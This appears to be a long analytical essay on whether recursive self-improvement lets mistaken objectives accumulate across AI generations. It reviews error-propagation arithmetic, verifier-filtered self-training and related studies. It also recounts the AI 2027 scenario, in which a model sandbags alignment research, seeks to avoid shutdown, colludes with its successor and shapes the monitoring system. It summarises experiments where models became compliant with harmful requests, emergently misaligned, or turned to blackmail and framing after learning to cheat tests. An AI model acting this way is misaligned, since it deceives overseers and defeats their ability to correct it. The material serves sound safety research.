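Clark makes a similar calculation in Import AI. The accuracy of an alignment technique that starts at 99.9% falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. He concludes that things can go wrong quite quickly unless a technique is perfectly accurate and there are theoretical grounds to expect it to stay accurate for smarter systems. This requirement is too strict if people can repair mistakes between generations, because his calculation assumes that every loss is permanent.

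The result depends heavily on whether mistaken objectives are permanent. Suppose the checks catch 80% of new changes, and each later generation also has a 10% chance of removing a mistaken objective it has inherited. The chance that the twentieth generation has one is then about 8%, and it never exceeds about 9%, however long the process continues. Without removal, the chance is 18% by the twentieth generation and keeps rising towards certainty.

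This calculation also assumes a constant catch rate. If the rate starts at 80% and falls by two percentage points per generation because systems become harder to understand, it reaches 42% by the twentieth generation, and the total risk rises from 18% to about 33%. The catch rate could just as well improve if each generation helps people build better tests.

Another assumption is that the checks succeed or fail independently each time. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that a laboratory's tests catch every relevant change, and a 20% chance that they catch none because they measure the wrong thing. The average catch rate is the same, but the chance of at least one uncaught change after 20 generations falls to about 13%. This lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if the tests catch nothing, one uncaught change is expected over the 20 generations, and several may accumulate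 without anyone noticing the first.

Nobody has measured p for a real line of successors, so the 5% is illustrative. The calculation also treats a changed objective as all-or-nothing and counts a trivial preference for tidy code the same as a readiness to deceive, so the 18% total is not the probability of catastrophe. It does show that a risk too small to notice in one generation can matter over 20, and that better checking can reduce that risk as effectively as better training.

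### What faster cycles do to the risk

The number of generations in a year matters as much as the risk in each. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that new AI models appear every four months on average. If each were a full generation with a 1% chance of an uncaught change, the risk would be about 3% a year. It would be about 11% with monthly generations and about 41% with weekly ones.

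These figures assume that a short cycle is as risky as a long one, which may not be true. If a monthly generation changes only a quarter as much as one that took four months to build, its chance of acquiring a mistaken objective might also be a quarter as large. The annual risk would then remain about 3%. Faster cycles raise the annual risk if laboratories fit more change into the year, or if each cycle adds some risk regardless of how much changes, for example because the system trains afresh on its predecessor's output.

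Speed can also weaken the checks. With monthly generations, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% would raise the annual risk from 11% to about 26%. Suppose reviewers can examine 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the faults in them. If the systems produce 400 changes a day and the laboratory accepts them all, review catches only 20% of the faults. In the 20-generation example, that catch rate gives a total risk of about 56%. Reviewers can catch more faults by examining the riskiest changes, if they can identify them.

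A laboratory can instead make changes wait for human review, which preserves the checks but slows the loop. Sceptics cite this human bottleneck as a reason to doubt runaway improvement. The argument for alarm therefore depends on laboratories relieving the bottleneck by lowering their standards or by relying on AI reviewers with blind spots of their own. Competition gives laboratories a reason to do this but does not force them to.

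Human approval may also become a formality. Conitzer worries that people will have difficulty understanding the process, yet let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple systems in familiar cases, he reasons, people would find it hard to resist a superhuman AI's arguments about its even more capable successor. He also allows that the process could stall and produce only somewhat better AI.

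### Anthropic's warning about rare misalignment

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*, accept that misalignment is rare in today's models. They warn that as models build their successors, it could grow "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. In the earlier formula, the chance p of a new mistake would rise while the share c that people catch would fall, so the risk would grow faster than in any row of the table.

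Favaro and Clark make this warning about one of three possible futures, in which AI systems become able to build their successors without people. They think another is more likely, in which AI does most of the work but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Even if full self-improvement happens, they suggest, models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions to alignment that people have missed. They might also be wise enough to stop development if they found none.

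The same feedback could also improve alignment, since a model slightly better aligned than its predecessor could help make the next one better still. The outcome depends on whether each generation corrects more mistakes about objectives than it adds. Favaro and Clark concede that people may be unable to build tools that would show them whether this is happening.

Goldstein thinks Anthropic has understated the danger. He adds that self-improving systems might communicate in ways people cannot follow, and he expects the time to develop new models to shrink from months to seconds. The concern about communication strengthens the fourth premise. The forecast about speed is much less convincing, because even a flawless system would need time to run experiments and train a large successor.

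### The chain of successors in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction accompanied by forecasts, gives the most detailed account of how mistaken objectives might pass down a line of models. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help develop the next. OpenBrain gives the models a written specification of the goals and rules they should follow, but cannot check whether a model has really adopted it.

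Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it tends to tell people what they want to hear. OpenBrain uses its help to develop Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. Training has made Agent-3 honest about things the company can verify, such as well-defined machine learning results. On other matters, it tries to look good rather than do what is good. People need several days to check one day of its work, so the less capable Agent-2 helps supervise it.

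Agent-3 makes some effort to align Agent-4 with the specification and is not plotting against anyone, but it fails for much the same reasons as the staff. Neither can reliably distinguish success from failure, and the people in charge are unwilling to sacrifice performance for safety. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through intensive training that mainly rewards success at difficult tasks. It ends up with the goals of continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown.

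In the scenario, Agent-4 keeps doing its assigned tasks, partly because people would notice if it became less useful and would train that out of it. They have no comparable way to notice that its objectives have changed. It deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. One warning sign is that it gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers disturb its internal workings with random noise, as though it had been putting part of its ability into sabotaging them. A committee still votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

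In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain still uses its older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system itself.

Mistaken objectives are passed along this chain in two ways. Up to Agent-4, they arise and spread by accident, through imperfect training and inadequate checks. From Agent-4 to Agent-5, a capable system deliberately passes on its objectives. The argument from brittleness depends only on the accidental process. Deliberate transmission requires a system that understands its own situation, keeps a secret and solves a hard technical problem, so it would be odd to cite today's error-prone models as evidence that it will happen.

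An AI that deliberately tries to pass on its goals might struggle to align its successor, just as people struggle to align AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that the two problems are related, but replies that Agent-4, an AI in the AI 2027 scenario, puts perhaps a thousand times as much quality-adjusted effort into the task as people could. He also suggests that reproducing a goal that training has already produced once may be easier than instilling a different one. He is less sure of this explanation, and the scenario relies more on the first.

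A system that recognised the difficulty might refuse to build a successor. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, suggests that Agent-4 might fear a misaligned Agent-5 and hold back until it had strong guarantees. The AI's self-interest would then slow recursive self-improvement. But it would do little to stop systems from passing on mistaken goals by accident, because Agent-3 doesn't understand how far its own objectives have strayed and so has no reason to hesitate.

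Lifland acknowledges that little evidence supports this part of the scenario. The team discussed at a whiteboard what goals each model would have and why. It had built quantitative models of the speed of progress, but had none of alignment. He recalls giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says he is generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The scenario shows how the premises could fit together, but not how likely they are to be true.

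The dates were uncertain too. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but it was not their median forecast. In the interview, Lifland put Kokotajlo's median at 2030, two years later than it had been when the scenario came out, and his own at about 2034 or 2035. A later date does not by itself weaken the argument, but slower progress from one model to the next would leave more time to check each one. The authors also say their story would be considerably more optimistic if AI systems still reasoned in readable English when they began to automate research, because people could then spot misalignment much more easily.

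### Whether a brittle system can be dangerous

Critics can object that the argument for alarm assumes a system reliable enough to improve itself but too error-prone to keep to its makers' goals. A system that reliable may also keep to those goals, and one too brittle to do research is presumably too brittle to be dangerous.

A system can be reliable at finishing tasks but unreliable at respecting limits while doing so, as Agent-3 is in the scenario. The second half of this objection treats these as a single quality. The alarming argument depends on a system being competent at research but having unreliable objectives, not on it being generally incompetent.

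The argument applies even if the systems are not fully competent and their lapses are rare. Suppose a laboratory's agents carry out 10,000 research tasks a day, complete 95% of them and take a forbidden shortcut in one task out of 200. The laboratory would have strong reason to keep using them. But they would take 50 forbidden shortcuts a day, any of which could become a stored skill or an example in the next model's training data.

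The first half of the objection is stronger. Brittleness that slows research reduces the number of generations in which objectives can drift and gives people longer to examine each one. If each generation has a 1% chance of an uncaught change in objectives, the total risk over three generations is only about 3%. A brittle model that loses track of long projects would also have trouble carrying out a secret plan over months, so its mistaken objectives should tend to appear as clumsy violations that people can see.

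That protection may be temporary, because models can become more capable without their objectives improving. Suppose a line of models goes through ten brittle generations, each with the same 1% risk of acquiring a mistaken objective, before a new method makes the models reliable. By then there is about a 10% chance that the line has acquired one. The objective may have spoiled only a few experiments while the models were brittle, but the reliable model could pursue it much more effectively. A laboratory can train that model from scratch, without the old weights, but it will still learn from data, code and tests that its predecessors helped to produce.

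## Which errors survive repeated rounds of training

The two arguments first differ on what happens to errors in an improvement loop. If each round of training removes more errors than it adds, the system can keep improving, and mistaken objectives might disappear along with other faults. If each round builds on the errors of the last, improvement may stall, as the sceptics expect, or continue with the errors still in the system. The outcome depends on whether the errors are random or systematic, and on whether the verifier can detect them.

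### Random and systematic error

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose the right answer to a calculation is 100, and a model answers 97 on one attempt and 107 on the next. The average answer is 102. The bias is the distance from that average to the truth, here 2, and it measures systematic error. The variance is the average squared distance of the attempts from their own average, here 25, and it measures random error. Together they make up the average squared error:

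error = bias² + variance

In this case, the mean squared error of 29 is the sum of a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 25. If the model keeps answering 97 and 107 equally often, averaging its answers removes the variance, but the result is still 102, which is off by 2.

Random and steady errors grow at different speeds over many rounds of training. Suppose a system starts where its makers want it, and each round pushes it one unit left or right at random, plus 0.2 units to the right. The random pushes partly cancel, so after n rounds they have typically moved the system √n units, while the steady pushes have moved it 0.2n units. After four rounds, the random part is 2 and the steady part is 0.8. Both reach 5 at round 25, and by round 100 they are 10 and 20. A laboratory that watched only the first few rounds would think random error was its main problem.

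If the laboratory averages four independent attempts in every round, the random push halves, and the accumulated steady error overtakes the random error by round 7. Correction helps more than averaging. If a check in each round pulls the system back by a tenth of its distance from the target, the random error settles at about 2.3 units and the steady error at 2, however long the process runs. But if the check doesn't detect the steady push, it corrects only the random error, and the steady error becomes the larger of the two in round 11 and keeps growing.

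### Whether the errors of capable models scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They gave each task to a language model at least 30 times and calculated its error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. The score ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors all scatter around the right answer.

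The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from China, all from 2025 or earlier. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

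The results by model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, though the trend was noisy, less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the size of these models increased, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

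Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. That would be good news for people worried about objective drift, because a goal that changes from one attempt to the next is hard to pass on.

Critics objected to this reading soon after the paper appeared. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that the measure is a ratio, so it does not show how large a model's errors are overall. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never errs, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also found that the evidence on model size was weak and, if anything, suggested that incoherence falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for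 instance, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a model with almost no bias would be much better to have, since any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He defended the result on task length as extremely robust but called the relationship with model size complex. Hägele and colleagues call that relationship "inconsistent" in their revised summary.

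*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whatever model answered them. In October, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that most conventional measures of consistency improve as models get larger when applied to the same raw data. So there is fair evidence that errors scatter more on long tasks, but no good basis for predicting how that scatter changes as models grow.

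For an improvement loop, the ratio matters less than the absolute size of the bias, which determines how far each round pushes the model in the same direction. The tests are also limited because Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers. They warn that where the training objective itself is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models grow more capable. More capable models would then come closer to meeting the wrong objective.

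### How a random slip becomes a lasting error

A random error can lead to later errors that aren't random. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines what happens within a single long answer after a model makes something up. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. If it chooses a wrong one by chance, it bases the rest of the answer on text that includes the error.

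Chakrabarti compared models with a stronger one at each step and split their disagreement into an average gap and a spread. The spread's share of the squared error rose from 31% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) to 49% in one with 14 billion. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the chance that an unsupported claim would follow a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as size increased. But compared with a supported claim, an unsupported one made the next claim 8% more likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 71% more likely in the largest.

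The models' own uncertainty was a poor warning of errors because it returned almost to normal within one step. When Chakrabarti used the stronger model to reduce the spread, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%, so an outside reference could correct errors that the models' own signals did not reveal.

Something similar may happen between generations. A successor learns from its predecessor's answers, including those that were wrong by chance. In a large training set, many of these errors should cancel because they point in different directions. But a verifier that catches some kinds of error more often than others can stop them from cancelling. Suppose a model writes 100 programs that are too slow and 100 that are insecure, and the verifier rejects 90 of the slow ones but only 10 of the insecure ones. That leaves 10 slow programs and 90 insecure ones in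 the training set, which pushes the successor towards insecure code even though its predecessor made both errors equally often.

### The verifier as a filter

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A verifier that catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct output will accept 820, including 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 2.4%. A second pass should catch 18 of those 20 if the verifier missed them by chance, but further passes will catch none if it cannot detect that kind of error.

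The table shows the second case over repeated rounds of training. It assumes that each round halves the errors the verifier can detect. The errors the verifier can't detect either stay constant or grow by a fifth each round, because the successor learns from the accepted mistakes. The figures are errors per 1,000 outputs, and the rates are invented.

| Rounds of training | Errors the verifier can see | Unseen errors, if constant | Unseen errors, if growing |
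|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 20 | 41 |
| 8 | 1 | 20 | 86 |
| 13 | almost 0 | 20 | 214 |

If the number of unseen errors stays constant, the loop removes most of its errors by round 4, although about two-thirds of those left are then unseen. If the number of unseen errors grows, the total falls from 200 to about 53 in the first four rounds, then climbs back above 200 by round 13. The verifier's count falls throughout, so a laboratory relying on it would believe the system was steadily improving.

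Using another company's model as the verifier may help less than hoped. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites findings that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differ, and that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. These findings are compatible with the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured, because one model's repeated attempts can vary widely while different models still tend towards the same wrong answers on average. In their test with o4-mini, averaging several attempts cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged.

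### Why a closed loop has no direction

A loop is closed when the same family of models supplies the training data, the targets and the judgments, and nothing independent decides what is correct. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why such a loop has no built-in tendency to improve. Suppose a successor R trains only to reproduce the outputs of its predecessor Q. Its expected loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

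H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of Q's outputs, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far R differs from Q and is zero when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q.

In practice, the copy is slightly worse because the training sample is finite. An output that occurs once in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples, and in a purely imitative loop a lost output cannot return. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. With N samples per round, a simple model of repeated copying loses an average of 1/N of its remaining diversity each round. If N is 100, about half is lost after 69 rounds.

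Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 under the name "model collapse". They trained successive models on their predecessors' output, and the models first lost rare cases and then became worse overall. Later work, which Zenil and colleagues review, found that the damage depends on how the synthetic data are used, though many people had at first concluded that AI could not learn from AI-generated data at all. Models can collapse when synthetic data replace the original data, but keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to them can prevent this.

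A small amount of outside data can be enough to correct a model's errors. Suppose a tenth of each update comes from a correct outside source and the rest from the current model. The gap between the model and the source shrinks by a tenth per round and is down to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The gap can eventually close even if the outside share falls towards zero, as it does when the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter and so on. If the share falls faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its original size. The result depends on the cumulative influence of the outside data. It also assumes that the source is correct, since the model would converge in the same way on a source with a consistent error.

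Mixing ordinary data into training may also keep models from contradicting themselves. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how often the answers contradicted each other. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version retrained on insecure code gave answers describing five incompatible identities. Other versions retrained on narrow data were also less consistent than leading models. Adding innocuous data to the training of two of them restored their consistency, though the researchers ran only a few such trials. The inconsistency is modestly reassuring, because a model that contradicts itself about who it is has no stable objective to pass on to its successors. But a laboratory that fixes the contradictions might also make any remaining objective more stable.

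### What self-training adds to a model

In self-training, a model usually attempts many problems, a verifier selects the successful attempts, and the model or its successor trains on them. An independent verifier steers training toward successful attempts, which pure imitation does not do, but it is less clear how much a model can improve this way.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested repeated self-training with a 4-billion-parameter model and a small programming language for rearranging text, such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of a transformation and had to write a program that also worked on unseen examples. A computer could check every program exactly. Across four independent runs, the first round of self-training raised the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and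 the second round by 1.9. On harder tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

The original model could already solve many of these tasks given more attempts. On the easier set in one run, the trained model solved 53% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 46% for the original. Within 64 attempts, the original solved 68% and the trained model 61.5%. The same reversal occurred in all four runs. Training made good solutions more common but narrowed the range of tasks the model could solve with many attempts. A training loop can therefore lose correct solutions even with a perfect verifier, because rejecting wrong programs does not preserve rare correct ones.

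On about 11% of tasks in Strozzi's experiment, the original model found programs that fitted the two visible examples but none that worked on the hidden ones. A verifier that checked only the visible examples would have accepted those programs, and more attempts would have produced more of them.

Two rounds with one small model cannot show that all self-training eventually stops producing improvements. The exact verifier could reward only solutions the model had already found, and the method did not encourage exploration. Strozzi mentions a different experiment in which a model trained for much longer by trial and error solved problems that its original version had failed to solve at every number of attempts tested.

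### How much the verifier's precision matters

Gains grew over successive rounds of training in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete small computer games from short descriptions, and a verifier accepted a game only if it started in a standard game engine without errors. In each round, the researchers added the accepted games to a fixed set of reference games and retrained from the same base model. For types of game absent from the training, the share that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9% and then 42.2%. In three repeat runs, the average gains were 4.5, 13.1 and 17.3 percentage points.

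Much of the gain came from making existing abilities more dependable, although it looks like the pattern that the reassuring argument rules out. The starting model could already produce a working game for 84% of the test tasks if it had 32 attempts. For the other tasks, the trained model's advantage was equivalent to 25 to 35 times as many attempts. The success rate also had plenty of room to grow from a base of 8.8%, and gains must slow as it approaches 100%.

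The result depended on the verifier. Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient verifier, which accepted 887 of 888 games although only 73 of them could start cleanly. The model trained on that selection reached 8.6%, no better than before training. In a second set of experiments, on programming problems, they varied the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Training raised the success rate by 7.4 points at 100% precision, 3.6 at 50% and 1.9 at 25%, so the benefit was roughly proportional to precision.

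Mistakenly rejecting correct solutions did little harm in this setting. Hiding three-quarters of them while keeping the number of training examples the same changed the result by only 0.03 points, whereas replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. Generating four times as many candidates improved the result by 1.6 points with a strict verifier but had no clear effect with a lenient one. A laboratory can therefore make up for a low success rate by discarding most of what its models produce, provided that it can recognise which outputs are good.

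An exception occurs when the verifier's verdict is used directly as the reward, because the model then learns to avoid correct solutions that the verifier rejects. Zhou and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting a quarter of correct solutions in this kind of training lowered the model's score on its own practice attempts from 0.70 to 0.61. They also cite two studies that distinguish random from systematic verifier errors. One found that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts left the trained model within two points of one trained on clean verdicts. The other found that systematic errors could make training collapse.

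The game experiment also shows that a loop can improve while carrying errors its verifier does not test for. The verifier checked whether a game started cleanly, not whether it followed its description. Games that started cleanly rose from 8.8 to 42.2 per 100. Games that also followed their descriptions, as judged by a separate model that took no part in the training, rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, even though the loop never measured this. But on those figures, the share of working games that failed to follow their descriptions grew from about 43% to 66%. The verifier would accept those games, so the next round could train on similar ones.

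### Training the verifier itself

If the verifier limits the loop, a laboratory can try to improve the verifier. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from a loop in which one model solves a problem, a verifier criticises the solution, and the first model tries again. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose from one attempt to the next while accuracy stalled. People who find brittleness reassuring expect this kind of false progress from a closed loop.

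Their remedy relies on mistakes being easier to find when a correct solution is visible. They showed the verifier reference solutions during training and taught it to give the same criticism without them. On science questions that the first model had failed in every preliminary attempt, the success rate rose to 21.0%, compared with 1.5% without verification and 2.1% with the untrained verifier. An 8-billion-parameter model with the trained verifier beat a model almost 30 times its size working alone, which got 8.0%.

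The benefit carried over to the model that wrote the solutions. After this model had stopped improving under ordinary training, Wu and Raghunathan trained it further with the verifier's criticism. Its success rate on first attempts at hard mathematics problems, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra ordinary training gave no improvement. Sceptics therefore cannot assume that a stalled loop has reached the limit of the model, because the training signal may be the limit.

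The training still relied on answers from outside the loop, however. The verifier learned from reference solutions, and an answer key determined the reward for the model that wrote solutions. In one variant, the model learned from its own criticism without seeing reference solutions, and its first attempts improved almost as much, but its reward still came from an answer key. The researchers also trained the solution-writing model for only one round, so the experiment does not show how long the gains would continue.

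### What each side can claim

People who find brittleness reassuring can argue that an AI system cannot improve just by confirming its own outputs. Without a check that can prove those outputs wrong, it tends to repeat them, produce a narrower range of them or inflate its own scores. People can provide that check, but Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules of chess, a proof checker or the measured speed of a program can too, even if AI generates almost all the training data.

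This weakens the reassuring argument in areas where progress can be measured dependably. One example is making existing systems faster, where Kapoor and Narayanan already accept that agents are productive. In open-ended research, the system may have to invent new tests. If an improved model also writes the tests for its successor, the model's errors can carry over into those tests.

Those who find brittleness alarming can argue that a loop can advance even when outside checks are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues' models got much better at writing working games, though most of those games still failed to meet part of the request. A changed objective could likewise survive if it did not affect what the verifier measured. But these experiments measured ability, so they do not show how often self-training changes objectives or weakens safety behaviour from earlier training.

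## Whether objectives drift while abilities hold up

The argument for alarm depends on a model's objectives going wrong while its abilities stay intact, because an improvement loop would tend to reject a model that did worse research. Several experiments have tested whether systems can keep doing their work well while they start to pursue a different goal or stop obeying a limit. Most of these experiments used small models and few rounds of training.

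### How safe models became unsafe on their own answers

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took models that refused harmful requests and trained them on their own answers, which were safe at the start. The models gradually began to comply with harmful requests, an effect the researchers call progressive misalignment.

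Their method, recursive self-distillation, gives one model two roles. As the teacher, the model sees a question together with some extra text, such as feedback or an instruction. As the student, it sees only the question, and training adjusts it to give each possible next word the probability that the teacher gives it. The student therefore learns to behave as if the extra text were there. After each adjustment, the updated model takes over both roles. For a question x, extra text f and an answer that so far reads y, training reduces the quantity

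D( π(next word | x, f, y) ‖ π(next word | x, y) )

added up over every position in the answer. Here π stands for the model's probabilities, and D measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. In this "off-policy" version, the model writes its practice answers with the extra text in view. In the "on-policy" version, it writes them without the extra text, and the two sets of probabilities change places in the formula.

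The training set had only 20 questions, all harmful requests on topics such as weapons, violence, hacking and self-harm. Both starting models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, refused or answered safely every time. The extra text was one of three short cues. "I like Owls" is unrelated to the requests, and "Excellent" is vague praise. "Do not help with my request" was a control, because it should make refusals more likely.

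The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that includes none of the training questions. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised the share of requests that Qwen3 14B complied with from 31% to 97%, and the share for Phi-4 14B from 26% to 94%. With "I like Owls", Phi-4's share rose to 89%. On-policy training had a smaller effect. Compliance was 47–57% after "Excellent", and Qwen3 complied with 73% of requests after "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

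Scores on school mathematics problems and on a test of following explicit instructions did not fall, so a laboratory that checked only those scores would have had no reason to reject the trained models.

More natural feedback had a similar effect. Another model played a friendly user, either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical usefulness, and was told to accept refusals. Compliance by Qwen3 14B rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated users had to respond positively to whatever Qwen3 wrote, so they praised its refusals at first, but also praised its compliance once it started to comply.

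Across six sizes of Qwen3, the change in compliance increased steadily with model size. Compliance fell in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, which has 32 billion. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left less room for a rise. The researchers also suggest that larger models react more strongly to extra text, which gives the student a larger shift to copy.

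The effect seems to depend on updating the teacher. When the researchers kept the original model as the teacher, or trained directly on its 20 safe answers, compliance did not rise. They tentatively suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few words, and that each round adds to the previous shift. Suppose the odds that an answer opens with something other than a refusal are 1 to 99, and the cue multiplies those odds by 1.2. With a fixed teacher, the student ends up at 1.2 to 99, a chance of about 1.2%. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue multiplies the odds again every round, and after 25 rounds the chance is about 49%. The real process must be less direct, because at the start the cues left compliance unchanged or lowered it. But the trained models did differ from the original mainly in the first few words of their answers.

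### Where the effect stops

In preliminary trials, randomly chosen harmless questions did not cause misalignment. Selected harmless questions did. The researchers used answers from an already misaligned model to calculate which questions would push the weights towards compliance, then trained on the highest-scoring ones. The table shows how many SORRY-Bench requests each model complied with after off-policy training with "Excellent".

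| Training questions | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| All harmful | 97% | 94% |
| A quarter harmful, the rest random and harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless, ranked as most likely to cause compliance | 83% | 70% |
| Harmless, ranked as least likely to cause compliance | 28% | 55% |

Mixing in harmless questions gave little protection here, although Qwen3's compliance fell to 14% in one on-policy run with the same mixture. The last row is harder to explain, because Phi-4's compliance doubled after training on the questions that should have been the safest. That fits poorly with the finding that random harmless questions have no effect. The researchers do not yet have a dependable way to identify safe training data.

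Some evidence supports the reassuring argument, since with enough training the models broke down and produced nonsense or repeated the cue. For each model, the researchers chose the most misaligned version among those that gave broken answers less than 5% of the time, so the headline figures describe the worst case short of breakdown. A laboratory would also discard the broken versions, but it could keep a compliant one that still worked.

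The training also did not aim to improve the models' abilities. They held up, but the experiment does not show ability growing while safety declines. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether safety would decline if the same method were used to improve a model's programming ability. They tested only two families of open-weight models, all far smaller than the systems that leading laboratories use for research.

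The compliance figures also reveal little about what the models pursue. A model that explains how to run a cyberattack when asked is still doing what its user wants. It has lost a limit, which is one form of objective drift, but the experiment gives no evidence that it has acquired an aim of its own.

### How narrow training changes wider behaviour

Compliance with harmful requests and wider misbehaviour can occur separately. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before this training, including the assertion that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero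 for weaker models. The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, so the misaligned answers were not just the output of a broken model.

They call this effect emergent misalignment. The models that showed it usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models they had trained to comply with such requests did not show the wider misbehaviour. A rise in compliance like the one in the self-distillation experiment is therefore not evidence of emergent misalignment.

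The misbehaviour did not appear when the same flawed code answered a user's request for insecure examples, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the intent that the answers seem to express as well as from their content. They describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it does not closely resemble that of a successor that competently pursues a mistaken objective. They also cite work in which further training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misbehaviour.

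Specification gaming is a more likely source of such changes in a real improvement loop, because laboratories train models on tests that a model can sometimes pass by cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. Each of the five training runs took 24 steps.

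As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand its AI trading programme. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable didn't stop it from cheating, but kept its other misbehaviour close to that of models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same belief beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. When questioned, the model spoke favourably of cheating and kept that view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not trained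 on the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In recursive self-improvement, a model that gives all the right answers in one generation may likewise react badly to the training that produces the next.

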